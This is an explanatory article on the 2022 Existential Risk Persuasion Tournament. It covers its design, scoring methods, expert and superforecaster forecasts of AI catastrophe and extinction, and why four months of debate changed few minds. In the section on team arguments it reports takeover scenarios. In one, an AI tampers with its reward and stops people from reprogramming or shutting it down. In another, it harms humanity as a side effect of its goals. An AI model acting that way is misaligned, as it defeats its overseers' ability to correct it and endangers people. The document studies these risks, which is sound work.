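# What AI experts forecast about AI catastrophe and extinction in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

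## Who the experts were and how their forecasts were collected

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated how likely artificial intelligence, nuclear war, pathogens and other dangers were to kill a large part of humanity, or all of it, by dates up to 2100, and then spent months trying to change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group run by the economist Ezra Karger, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and Josh Rosenberg, organised the tournament and published its first results in July 2023. About half the participants were experts on at least one of these risks. The rest were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. At the end of the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the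 superforecasters' was 0.38%.

Karger and Tetlock applied for a grant in the summer of 2021. In a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said that the philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his personal estimates for each risk. Many people cited those estimates, though they came from one person who was not a specialist in every field covered. COVID-19 had also made pandemic risk vivid, and some people claimed to have predicted it. Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of many people's views on all these risks together but found none, and the work they did find used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction.

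The team spent about six months on definitions, and participants got roughly three pages on what would count as an existential catastrophe caused by AI. An AI catastrophe means that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. AI extinction means that AI causes human extinction or a fall in world population below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a later review of the tournament, lists two further aims of the tournament, which were to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other and whether accuracy on short-range questions is associated with particular views about the long run.

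The word "superforecaster" comes from tournaments that IARPA, a research funding agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored in the early 2010s and that Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the project's best method of pooling forecasts was on the right side of 50/50 for 86.2% of daily forecasts, and it beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%. Superforecasters were the individuals who did best over a year or two on questions such as who would win a foreign election, where the price of gold would stand, or whether a country would see protests. That record is real, but it covers one kind of question. Karger notes that most evidence about good forecasting comes from cases where the true probability lies between 20% and 80%, while the central questions of the XPT concern small probabilities, many decades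 out, in technical fields.

### The 80 experts

According to FRI's report, the tournament had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. (Some FRI posts swap the totals, but the expert subgroups add up to 80.) The experts included 32 in AI, 15 in general existential risk, who study long-run threats to humanity as a whole, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate. FRI recruited experts roughly in proportion to the number of questions on each topic, and AI had the most questions. On AI questions, FRI calls the 32 AI experts "domain experts" and reports their answers separately from those of the other experts, so the domain-expert medians on AI come from at most 32 people.

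FRI wrote to organisations working on existential risk, to university departments, and to academic and company research labs. It also asked its professional contacts to pass the invitation on, and advertised on blogs, Twitter and the online forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often prioritise existential risk. In the advertisement, FRI asked for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could give at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It encouraged anyone unsure of their qualifications to apply anyway.

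About 500 people applied to take part as experts. Two analysts independently sorted them by publication record and work history, and a third person settled disagreements after a group discussion. The same analysts assigned each expert to a field. The experts they chose ranged from well-published AI researchers at leading labs to graduate students with a background in synthetic biology and generalists at think tanks. The Forecasting Research Institute has kept institutions and job titles confidential, so outsiders cannot check how senior the 32 AI experts were. Across all fields, 44% of the experts reported spending more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

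### Four stages

Every participant had to answer the core questions about catastrophe and extinction in all fields. Each was also given a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on topics such as AI progress and spending on the largest AI training runs, and could choose to answer more of them. FRI's later total of 172 questions probably counts each target date separately.

1. Participants forecast alone, before seeing anyone else's numbers.
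2. FRI put them on teams with their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from all the fields. They discussed the questions on an online platform and revised their forecasts.
3. FRI merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters now argued with each other directly, and asked for another round of revisions.
4. Each team looked at the forecasts of the other teams and updated if it found something new there.

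At every stage, participants gave reasons for their forecasts, and teams wrote rationales that summarized the arguments for and against their forecasts. All this writing came to more than five million words.

Participants made their first-stage forecasts independently, so comparing these with the last-stage forecasts should show how discussion affected people's views. This comparison is possible for the core risk questions but mostly not for the shorter-run questions, because too few people answered the same ones at both the start and the end. Karger acknowledges this flaw and says he would now ask fewer questions.

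### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

The advertisement promised between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Paying for accuracy is straightforward for questions with an answer by 2030. FRI put grant money in escrow for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe.

The best-known such rule is the Brier score, which penalises a forecaster by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance and reports 30%, her expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she reports 10% or 50% instead, it rises to 0.25.

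None of this works for forecasts about 2100. Most participants will be dead by then, a small bonus 78 years away wouldn't motivate anyone, and if humanity goes extinct, no one will be left to be paid. Shortly before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explained in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on such questions comes too slowly and that good short-run substitutes are hard to find. They proposed scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments. The main version of this idea is called reciprocal scoring.

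*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that divides forecasters with strong track records into independent groups and asks each person to predict the median forecast of the other group, with bigger prizes for closer predictions. The XPT adapted this by asking participants for three numbers on each long-run risk question: their own belief, a prediction of what the superforecasters would say, and a prediction of what the experts in the field would say. Participants could earn rewards only for the two predictions.

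To use invented numbers, suppose the superforecasters' median for some disaster turns out to be 2%, the experts' median turns out to be 8%, and the penalty is the squared error in percentage points.

| Invented participant | Own belief (unscored) | Predicted superforecaster median | Predicted expert median | Total penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30% | 3% | 9% | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| B | 0.1% | 3% | 9% | 1 + 1 = 2 |
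| C | 8% | 8% | 8% | 36 + 0 = 36 |

A and B disagree about the danger by a factor of 300 and earn the same. C holds exactly the typical expert view, assumes that everyone else does too, and does far worse. Participants are rewarded for knowing what other people think. The number they entered in the "own belief" column did not affect their pay, so the incentive for accuracy did not apply directly to the figures that FRI's report mainly presents, including the 3% and the 0.38%. Earlier surveys of expert opinion on existential risk did not pay for accuracy either.

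Karger and colleagues argue that asking forecasters to predict one another's answers can bring out honest estimates. They imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all write zero without doing any research, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because anyone who departs from it alone loses the prize. But if Anna always does the serious modelling, Bob and Charlie know this, and everyone expects serious modelling to lead to the same answer, then only the third outcome is stable.

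Their formal model says the same thing with more moving parts. A forecaster submits a forecast *f* and receives

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

where θ is the truth, f̄ is the average of the other forecasts, α is how much she cares about being right, π is the prize for being close to the others, and C(e) is the cost of her effort. Her best answer is a weighted average of what she thinks is true and what she thinks the others will say. In the model those two coincide. Everyone receives an unbiased signal of the truth, so her own signal is also her best guess at everyone else's average, and she reports it.

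That assumption looks weak in the XPT. An AI expert who puts the risk at 10% and expects superforecasters to be sceptical should predict a low number for them, so her prediction reveals little about her own belief. Karger and colleagues recognised this problem but argued that forecasters do not benefit from assuming that a group with a strong track record is biased. That may hold for questions such as next month's oil price, but nobody has a track record on extinction, and each side in the XPT could think the other systematically wrong.

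Private knowledge raises a similar problem, because a forecaster who has read something the other group has missed does better to ignore it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help less with a specialist's feel for a technical field, which the other side may hear about but not trust. Karger and colleagues also worry that forecasters will be lazy and that friends on opposite teams will collude, and they suggest anonymity and visible contributions to team discussions as safeguards.

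The main evidence offered for the method is an experiment from June 2021. Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after exclusions set in advance. They asked each participant ten questions about COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, the weather, the stock market, and oil prices on June 30, less than four weeks away. They randomly split the participants into three groups. One competed for $100 prizes under Brier scoring, one competed for the same prizes by predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the control group's prizes were assigned by lottery.

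On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the controls. The Brier and reciprocal groups were statistically indistinguishable, and the reciprocal group clearly beat the controls. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (−0.51 against −0.61) but better than no incentive (−0.32). The 17 superforecasters who took part had the lowest median error on both measures.

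Asking ordinary people to predict the views of a well-informed panel can make them try harder, and their forecasts are about as accurate as those of people paid for predicting the actual outcome correctly. But the experiment only covered published quantities a few weeks ahead, for which recent data were available. Whether the result holds for forecasts about 2100 is unknown and cannot yet be tested. Karger himself says the method depends on whose views people are asked to predict, since a forecaster guessing what a random New Yorker thinks about a complicated topic might sensibly answer 50%.

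The reciprocal predictions can also be used to measure skill. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* explains that events depend partly on luck, which makes any score based on outcomes less precise, and that forecasters can instead be compared with the pooled forecasts of their peers. In the XPT, this comparison can be used to assess who understood the other side.

### Who signed up, and who stayed

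About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Attendance is a loose measure of allegiance, and the figure covers all 80 experts, with no separate figure for the 32 who worked on AI. Still, the effective altruism community is very concerned about existential risk, so a group drawn this heavily from it will probably give higher risk estimates than AI researchers in general.

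A reader of FRI's report made a subtler version of this criticism. Superforecasters already forecast as a hobby, but months of unusual forecasting work is an odd thing for a working scientist to agree to. The scientists who agree may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so more receptive to arguments that AI could end humanity. If so, personality explains part of the gap between the groups, and expertise explains less of it than it seems to. The idea is plausible but untested, and it would be worth FRI testing it, as the reader suggested.

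In its report, FRI itself warns that the experts who signed up cannot be treated as representative of their fields. FRI staff wrote that the biorisk experts were probably more worried than attendees of a mainstream health security conference would be, and that it was unclear what population a representative sample should come from. Karger calls the experts "a convenience sample" and says that some were younger than people usually expect experts to be. He considers the XPT's sampling worse than that of Katja Grace's surveys at the research group AI Impacts, which start from a defined list of computer science authors. Those surveys also have selection bias, because recipients choose whether to reply.

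About 51% of the experts (roughly 41 people) left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters (roughly 17). If the AI experts left at the same rate as the other experts, about 16 of them finished. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the dropout was "a big problem" for measuring how much people changed their minds, but a smaller one for the overall forecasts. He argued that the first forecasts were independent and the people who stayed hardly changed theirs, so the final figures should be close to what a full group would have given. He also thinks the people who left would not have changed their forecasts much, but this is a guess, since nobody observed them.

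It is unclear from his account whether the final medians include the last forecasts of experts who dropped out. If they do, the expert medians combine forecasts from people who went through the whole debate with forecasts from people who saw little of it. If not, the medians are based on about half the original experts. Because those who stayed changed their forecasts so little, including the dropouts should matter only if they started with different estimates. Comparing the two groups' first-stage forecasts would show whether they did. For a later study of nuclear risk, FRI chose to survey about 100 experts instead of asking them to debate online for four months.

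## What the experts forecast for 2030, 2050 and 2100

FRI asked participants for the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. It asked about AI catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dead within five years) for the same three dates. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results together with FRI, gives these medians:

| Outcome | Group | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
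| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The medians cover 88 superforecasters, but only about 72 stayed to the end, so the medians must include the last forecasts of people who dropped out. The AI experts' medians presumably do too, since the table includes 29 or 30 of the original 32 experts.

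For 2100, the AI experts' median forecast is about 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 7.9 times for extinction. For 2030, the ratios are 35 and 200, but both groups thought AI was very unlikely to cause human extinction by then. The experts' median was two in 10,000 and the superforecasters' was one in a million. In percentage points, the disagreement grows with time, from 0.02 points on extinction by 2030 to 2.6 by 2100.

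Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that whether to compare the forecasts by ratio or by difference depends on how they will be used. A cost-benefit calculation multiplies the probability by the size of the loss, so a policy that removes a tenth of the extinction risk is worth 7.9 times as much under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters'. A government that wants to keep the risk of catastrophe below 5% cares about the level of risk instead. It would have to cut the risk by more than half if the experts are right, but would not need to reduce it if the superforecasters are right.

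Neither question covers a future in which AI systems permanently take control but leave most people alive. Many people who worry about AI would count that as an existential catastrophe, so their estimates of "existential risk" are often higher than their estimates of extinction. Toby Ord's 10% figure, for example, is his estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity's long-term potential by 2120, so it isn't directly comparable with the experts' 3%.

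The AI figures are also easy to confuse with the figures for all causes together. Experts from every field gave a median of 20% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and 6% for extinction, and the superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. At one point in the interview, Karger gives the all-cause extinction figures, 6% and 1%, as the forecasts for AI extinction.

Experts and superforecasters both considered AI the most likely single cause of extinction, but superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe (4% versus 2.13%). Both groups put the probability of extinction by 2100 from natural dangers such as asteroids at about 0.004%. Karger had wondered whether experts simply give higher probabilities for everything, and this agreement suggests that they don't, at least for risks with a historical record.

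### What a median of 30 people can tell

The individual forecasts behind these medians vary widely. One reader of FRI's public data pooled the AI experts and superforecasters, excluded seven people who answered exactly zero, and found a 5th percentile of about one in a million and a 95th percentile of 37% for extinction from AI by 2100. The superforecasters alone also disagreed widely. In the first stage, one of them put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 21.9%, and at least one put it at zero.

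FRI mainly reports medians, which describe the middle forecaster well but show little about how many experts are very worried. If every expert above the middle had answered 90%, the median would still be 3%. A single high answer can noticeably raise an average, however. Among 29 people, one answer of 50% adds 1.7 percentage points.

FRI also published a confidence interval for each median. It calculated these by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the answers, allowing repeats, and recording how much the median varies. For extinction from all causes, the top of the interval is about twice the bottom for superforecasters, three times for experts and five times for the 15 general existential-risk experts.

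Small groups give wide intervals. If the 30 AI experts were a random sample from a larger population of experts, each would have a 50% chance of answering below that population's median, so the number who did would behave like the number of heads in 30 coin tosses. Nine or fewer heads, or 21 or more, come up about 4% of the time, so the range from the 10th-lowest answer to the 21st-lowest would contain the population's median about 96% of the time. When individual answers differ by factors of thousands, those two answers can easily be several-fold apart, so the difference between 12% and, say, 8% means little. The gap between the experts and the superforecasters is probably too large to be sampling noise.

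The experts were volunteers, not a random sample, and they had spent weeks reading one another's forecasts. If several members of a team settle on 3% because one of them argued well for it, their answers provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Rounding also makes the intervals around the medians look tighter, because many people pick the same convenient number. The intervals describe only where the median forecast lies, so if everyone in a group wrote down 3%, the interval would have zero width even if they were all deeply unsure.

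The Unjournal, an organisation that publishes open evaluations of research, released two reviews of FRI's report in the summer of 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. According to *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of these reviews with the later journal article, the evaluation summary lists several statistical complaints: the confidence intervals did not properly capture the uncertainty, FRI had not estimated how far forecasts depended on one another, and it had neither performed statistical inference nor chosen appropriate aggregation methods. The comparison found the same bootstrapped intervals in the journal article and no new measure of dependence. The complaint about dependence seems justified, because the tournament was designed to make forecasters influence one another. This dependence affects the precision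 of the 3% figure more than the finding that the two groups disagreed.

### How much of the gap is about timelines

Someone can think that advanced AI would be very dangerous and still give a low risk for this century because they don't expect it to arrive in time. In a postmortem survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to estimate the probability of human extinction if artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070, which helps separate views about danger from views about timing. FRI defined AGI as cheap AI systems that are "fully substitutable for human labor", or AI that transforms the world to a comparable degree. A second version of the question assumed transformative AI, defined as a year in which world GDP exceeds 115% of its highest level in any earlier year.

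| Question | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI extinction by 2100, nothing assumed | 0.225% | 2% (21 people) | 8.9 |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% (23 people) | 6 |
| Extinction by 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% (23 people) | 3 |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% (23 people) | 2.3 |
| Extinction by 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% (23 people) | 1.7 |

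The first row differs from the headline figures of 0.38% and 3% because it covers only the tournament forecasts of people who answered the survey.

Taken at face value, the forecasts imply that most of the disagreement is about what would happen once very capable AI existed, rather than when it will arrive. Assuming AGI by 2070 lowers the ratio only from 8.9 to 6, whereas it would fall to 1 if timelines explained the whole disagreement. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same, this closes about 18% of the gap (1 − ln 6 / ln 8.9), and assuming transformative AI closes about half. In percentage points, the gap grows from about 1.8 points to 5 with AGI and to 2 with transformative AI.

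The apparent tripling among AI experts, and the more than fourfold rise among superforecasters, could partly come from a change in wording. The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, while the postmortem question was just about "human extinction". If participants read it literally, they included nuclear war, pathogens and every other cause. The postmortem medians given AGI were 6% for AI experts and 1% for superforecasters, the same as the tournament medians that experts and superforecasters gave for extinction from all causes with nothing assumed. This could be a coincidence, since the all-cause 6% comes from experts in every field, not just AI.

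The assumption also allows very different timelines, since AGI "by 2070" could mean 2035, which leaves 65 years for things to go wrong before 2100, or 2069, which leaves 31. If the AI experts pictured an earlier date, timing still explains some of the remaining sixfold gap. The smaller gap for 2200 fits this, though with 23 experts it is weak evidence.

The superforecasters' timelines depended heavily on how advanced AI was defined. In the tournament, their median date for advanced AI, which FRI defined by a list of capabilities, was 2060. In the postmortem survey, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 3.75% chance of transformative AI. They evidently expected AI to pass a demanding list of tests long before it could replace human labour.

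### The experts who best predicted other people

Because FRI rewarded participants on the long-run questions for predicting the two groups' forecasts, it could also pick out those who did this best. The top fifth of the AI experts, five people, had much lower medians than the AI experts as a whole:

| Group | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2050 | Extinction by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
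| All AI experts | 5% | 12% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Five best predictors among them | 0.5% | 3% | 0.08% | 0.24% |
| All superforecasters | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Sixteen best predictors among them | 0.46% | 1.82% | 0.002% | 0.088% |

These five experts gave extinction by 2100 a lower probability than the typical superforecaster did. If people who understand others' views also judge the future better, that would be a reason to trust the lower estimates. Hadshar and FRI say some evidence links the two skills on short-range questions, but they don't know whether the link holds for forecasts decades ahead.

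With only five people, the median is the third-highest answer, and even the full range of answers would contain the median of a larger population only about 94% of the time, assuming random sampling. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, while both groups predicted experts' answers about equally well. Many superforecasters know each other and have discussed forecasts for years, so their advantage may come from knowing how the others think.

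The scores may also favour low estimates automatically. People often start from their own view when they guess what others think. A worried expert who does this will guess too high for the superforecasters and lose points, while an unworried one will guess close to their actual forecasts, whichever expert is right about AI. Consistent with this, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range AI forecasts. That isn't direct evidence that these participants were wrong about AI.

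### Did earlier estimates and the question format shape the answers?

FRI's background material on AI risk showed participants seven earlier forecasts and survey results: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. One critic doubted that it was a coincidence that the experts ended up close to 5%, the number that appeared four times. Such an effect would be anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay near a number they have just seen. The Unjournal's evaluation summary, as quoted in *Deep Analysis*, also raises this possibility.

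The list could also have held forecasts down. A participant who put AI extinction at 22% suspected that others had treated Ord's 10% as the extreme opinion and had not wanted to go above it. Another recalled that about one in eight members of their group had used the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's method with their own numbers. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of a chain of steps. The first four are that dangerous kinds of AI become feasible by 2070 (65%), that people have strong incentives to build them (80%), that safe versions are much harder to build (40%), and that some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage (65%). Together these give about 14%. Sharing such a method could make people's forecasts more similar even if they change every number in it.

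The superforecasters saw the same list and ended at 0.38%, so the list did not fix everyone's answer. The critic explains this by saying that superforecasters resist anchors better. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any result would fit it. Alternatively, the experts may have given figures near 5% because they already agreed with the earlier forecasters, some of whom came from the same community. To tell these explanations apart, FRI would have needed a group that didn't see the list.

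A separate survey of the public gives more reason to worry that these forecasts may depend on how the question is asked. FRI asked several hundred people online about the same risks. Their median forecasts for 2100 were 5% for extinction from all causes and 2% for extinction from AI, between the experts' and the superforecasters' figures. FRI then asked them again, this time showing them eight or ten examples of rare events with known probabilities and having them answer in the form "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. The median for extinction from all causes fell 750,000-fold to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

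FRI changed the examples and the format together, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. In follow-up work it removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger points out that these people may have had no idea how to use very small numbers, or they may have been trying to say "as unlikely as anything you can show me".

An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the effect was probably smaller in the tournament, because most of the experts arrived with considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The critic agreed that it would be smaller but disagreed about how much. A drop of about 750-fold, a thousand times smaller than the one in the public survey, would still cut the experts' 3% to 0.004%, and nobody had measured the effect among experts. Wording can affect specialists'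 answers too. The essay *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* points to a 2023 survey in which AI experts gave a median date of 2047 for AI matching humans at all tasks but 2116 for AI fully automating human labour.

In 2024 Karger said that FRI had not yet repeated the public experiment with experts or superforecasters. It had started a different one, led by the psychologist Pavel Atanasov, on rare events whose true frequency is known, so that researchers can check the answers. Karger demonstrated the idea on Luisa Rodriguez during the interview. Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. The example made her estimate higher and more accurate,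 so examples don't always lower people's estimates. After a few hundred people had given forecasts, some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, though Karger wasn't sure the result would hold up. Even if it does, extinction from AI has no base rate, unlike deaths from stings and lightning.

### Later surveys

More recent surveys give both higher and lower numbers, mostly because they cover different people and outcomes. Before a summit on existential security in February 2026, 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%. The respondents had chosen to work on existential risk, and the XPT questions leave out disempowerment. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. The 25% is therefore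 not evidence that the XPT's AI experts would now give a figure eight times their old one.

Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, asks questions closer to the XPT's. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Metaculus users' mean forecast for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. The AI portion happens to match the AI experts' 3%, but it comes from a mean, which a few very high forecasts can raise.

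In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least worried. The XPT recruited heavily among people already familiar with these ideas, so a broader sample of AI researchers might well have given a median below 3%. Field's finding doesn't show whether that lower forecast would be better or worse informed, because people may become worried by reading about AI safety, or may read about it because they are already worried.

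## Why four months of debate changed few minds

The AI experts became less worried during the tournament, but the superforecasters did not move toward them. The experts' median forecast for AI-caused extinction by 2100 fell from 6% in the first stage, when participants forecast alone, to 3% by the end. The superforecasters' median also fell, from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' final median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

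Karger, who gave these first-stage figures to Rodriguez and Harris, also saw some convergence on AI extinction by 2050 and on extinction from all causes, but overall he called persuasion "largely a wash". He thought the experts' forecasts might have fallen partly because of news during those months, as people began paying more attention to AI safety. The narrowing is statistically significant (p < 0.05) only if all the forecasts are treated as independent, but by then they were not independent.

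To encourage persuasion, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gave cash prizes to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. Yet few minds changed even among the most active participants, according to FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). This makes it less likely that the debate failed just because most people ignored it, although people with firm views may also post the most.

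Karger read the discussions as they happened and found their quality uneven. An expert would cite Toby Ord's estimates, a superforecaster would reply that these were one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and they would get no further. On other questions, participants changed their forecasts after someone pointed out a fact they had forgotten.

### What the teams argued about

The teams' rationales, which Hadshar and FRI summarised, contain serious arguments on both sides. On whether advanced AI would arrive in time, sceptical forecasters doubted that making models larger would be enough to reach AGI, and expected it to need at least one new scientific breakthrough. They also pointed out that AI enthusiasts had a record of overoptimistic predictions. Others answered that language models had picked up abilities nobody had programmed into them, such as simple arithmetic, and that most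 researchers ten years earlier would have thought the systems of 2022 very unlikely. One team accepted that specialised AI was often ahead of expert predictions but said that this was not the same as general AI. A sceptic who drew that distinction could accept every new result without changing their forecast. The postmortem survey's conditional forecasts suggest that agreeing on timing would probably have left most of the gap in place anyway.

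Many forecasters thought killing nearly everyone would be too hard for an AI. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand in uncontacted groups, well above the extinction question's limit of 5,000 survivors. Another team argued that an AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate the world's raccoons. A third expected the major military powers to fight back while the AI was still trying to take over mines, chip supplies and robot factories.

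The worried forecasters replied that an AI could kill everyone without hunting people down. It might lower atmospheric oxygen to stop metal corroding, or cool the planet to suit its computers, and people would die as a side effect. It might also invent weapons nobody has thought of yet. The probability of each scenario is hard to estimate. But the survival of remote groups can't be the main source of disagreement, because the experts' median forecast was also several times the superforecasters' for AI catastrophe, where the survival of those groups hardly matters.

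The teams also disagreed about whether advanced AI would be misaligned, meaning it would pursue goals its developers did not intend. Some forecasters saw no reason for an AI to wish people harm, and one team thought it would more likely control people than destroy them, because they could be useful to it. The main reply was that an AI could endanger people without wishing them harm. If an AI maximises a reward, tampering with the reward may be easier than earning it. People who noticed the tampering would want to reprogram the AI or shut it down, so it would have a reason to stop them.

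Optimists added that AI safety was a growing field and that AI systems could keep one another in check. One team answered with data from an earlier forecasting contest. Forecasters in that contest had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the only benchmark somewhat related to safety. The team acknowledged that this was a single data point.

Two teams disagreed about whether people would give AI power over nuclear weapons. One argued that nuclear warfare involves such long delays that an AI's speed would add nothing, so nobody would have a reason to give it control. The other argued that militaries want to respond faster to a suspected attack, so they would involve AI in the decision. More generally, optimists expected governments to regulate AI if it became dangerous, while pessimists expected people to give up control gradually because doing so was efficient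 and convenient.

Most of these arguments are about systems that did not exist in 2022 and how people would react to them, so few facts could have settled the debate. Pointing out a forgotten fact can settle a narrower question.

### Forecasts that nobody will score

In their 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues write that the lack of movement is puzzling if participants were Bayesian, meaning that they revised their probabilities methodically as evidence came in. Bayesians would normally treat an informed opponent's different answer as evidence and move at least a little. The lack of movement is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when there is less risk of an embarrassing score, as with forecasts about 2100.

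Their explanation rests on two findings. Strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. The first finding is consistent with the idea that they kept their short-range forecasts moderate because they expected those to be scored. The second suggests that they thought the case for high risk was more widely accepted than it was.

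The same pattern could arise in other ways. Someone who believes that AI will become dangerous only once it surpasses people, and that this will happen after 2030, would sincerely give moderate short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. Karger made a similar point to Rodriguez and Harris: near the start of a curve, it is hard to tell whether it will stay flat or grow exponentially. Selection may also contribute, to the extent that people count as strong proponents because their long-range forecasts are high.

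The overestimates could come from spending time mostly with like-minded people. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, writes in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) that he had spent so much time on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry about AI, that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent advances were mostly hype. He was therefore unprepared to explain why he disagreed with them. Someone in that position would overestimate the other participants' forecasts even without searching for confirming evidence.

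Karger also saw very little convergence on the short-range questions, where accuracy earned money. This is weak evidence that the absence of a score wasn't the main obstacle, because the groups disagreed less on those questions to begin with and the data on how short-range forecasts changed are limited. The two findings also concern only the worried side, so they don't explain why the superforecasters, whose median was already below 1%, moved further down.

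### What participants blamed

Several participants later wrote about what went wrong. These are anecdotes from a few people on a few teams, and they conflict in places.

McCluskey thought that discussion had sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks, but the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. The organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions out of 59 and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would rather have spent the time on a few points, such as when unaligned AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability. His main success was with someone who found it mysterious how an AI could understand causality. He pointed this person to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work, and the problem began to look solvable. He suspected that the same person had other objections that they never discussed.

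Damien Laird, another participant, doubted that written comment threads were suited to such complex topics and had wanted to set up calls. A third participant recalled that people had already been working for months when experts and superforecasters met, and that posting was optional at that stage. This participant thought other causes mattered more than fatigue, and wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

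Comments under Hadshar's article include harsher accounts. One participant said that only about a third of the group joined the discussion, and that one member believed humanity could not die out unless God decided it. Another had seen forecasters give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. But someone else found that most of the best discussions came in the later stages, which doesn't fit the fatigue explanation. A few careless answers have little effect on a median, so they can't explain why the groups stayed so far apart, though low effort could still have kept better arguments from reaching people.

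Karger accepts some of this criticism. FRI did not require participants to meet on video, and nobody stepped in to work out why two particular people still disagreed.

### A second attempt with 22 people

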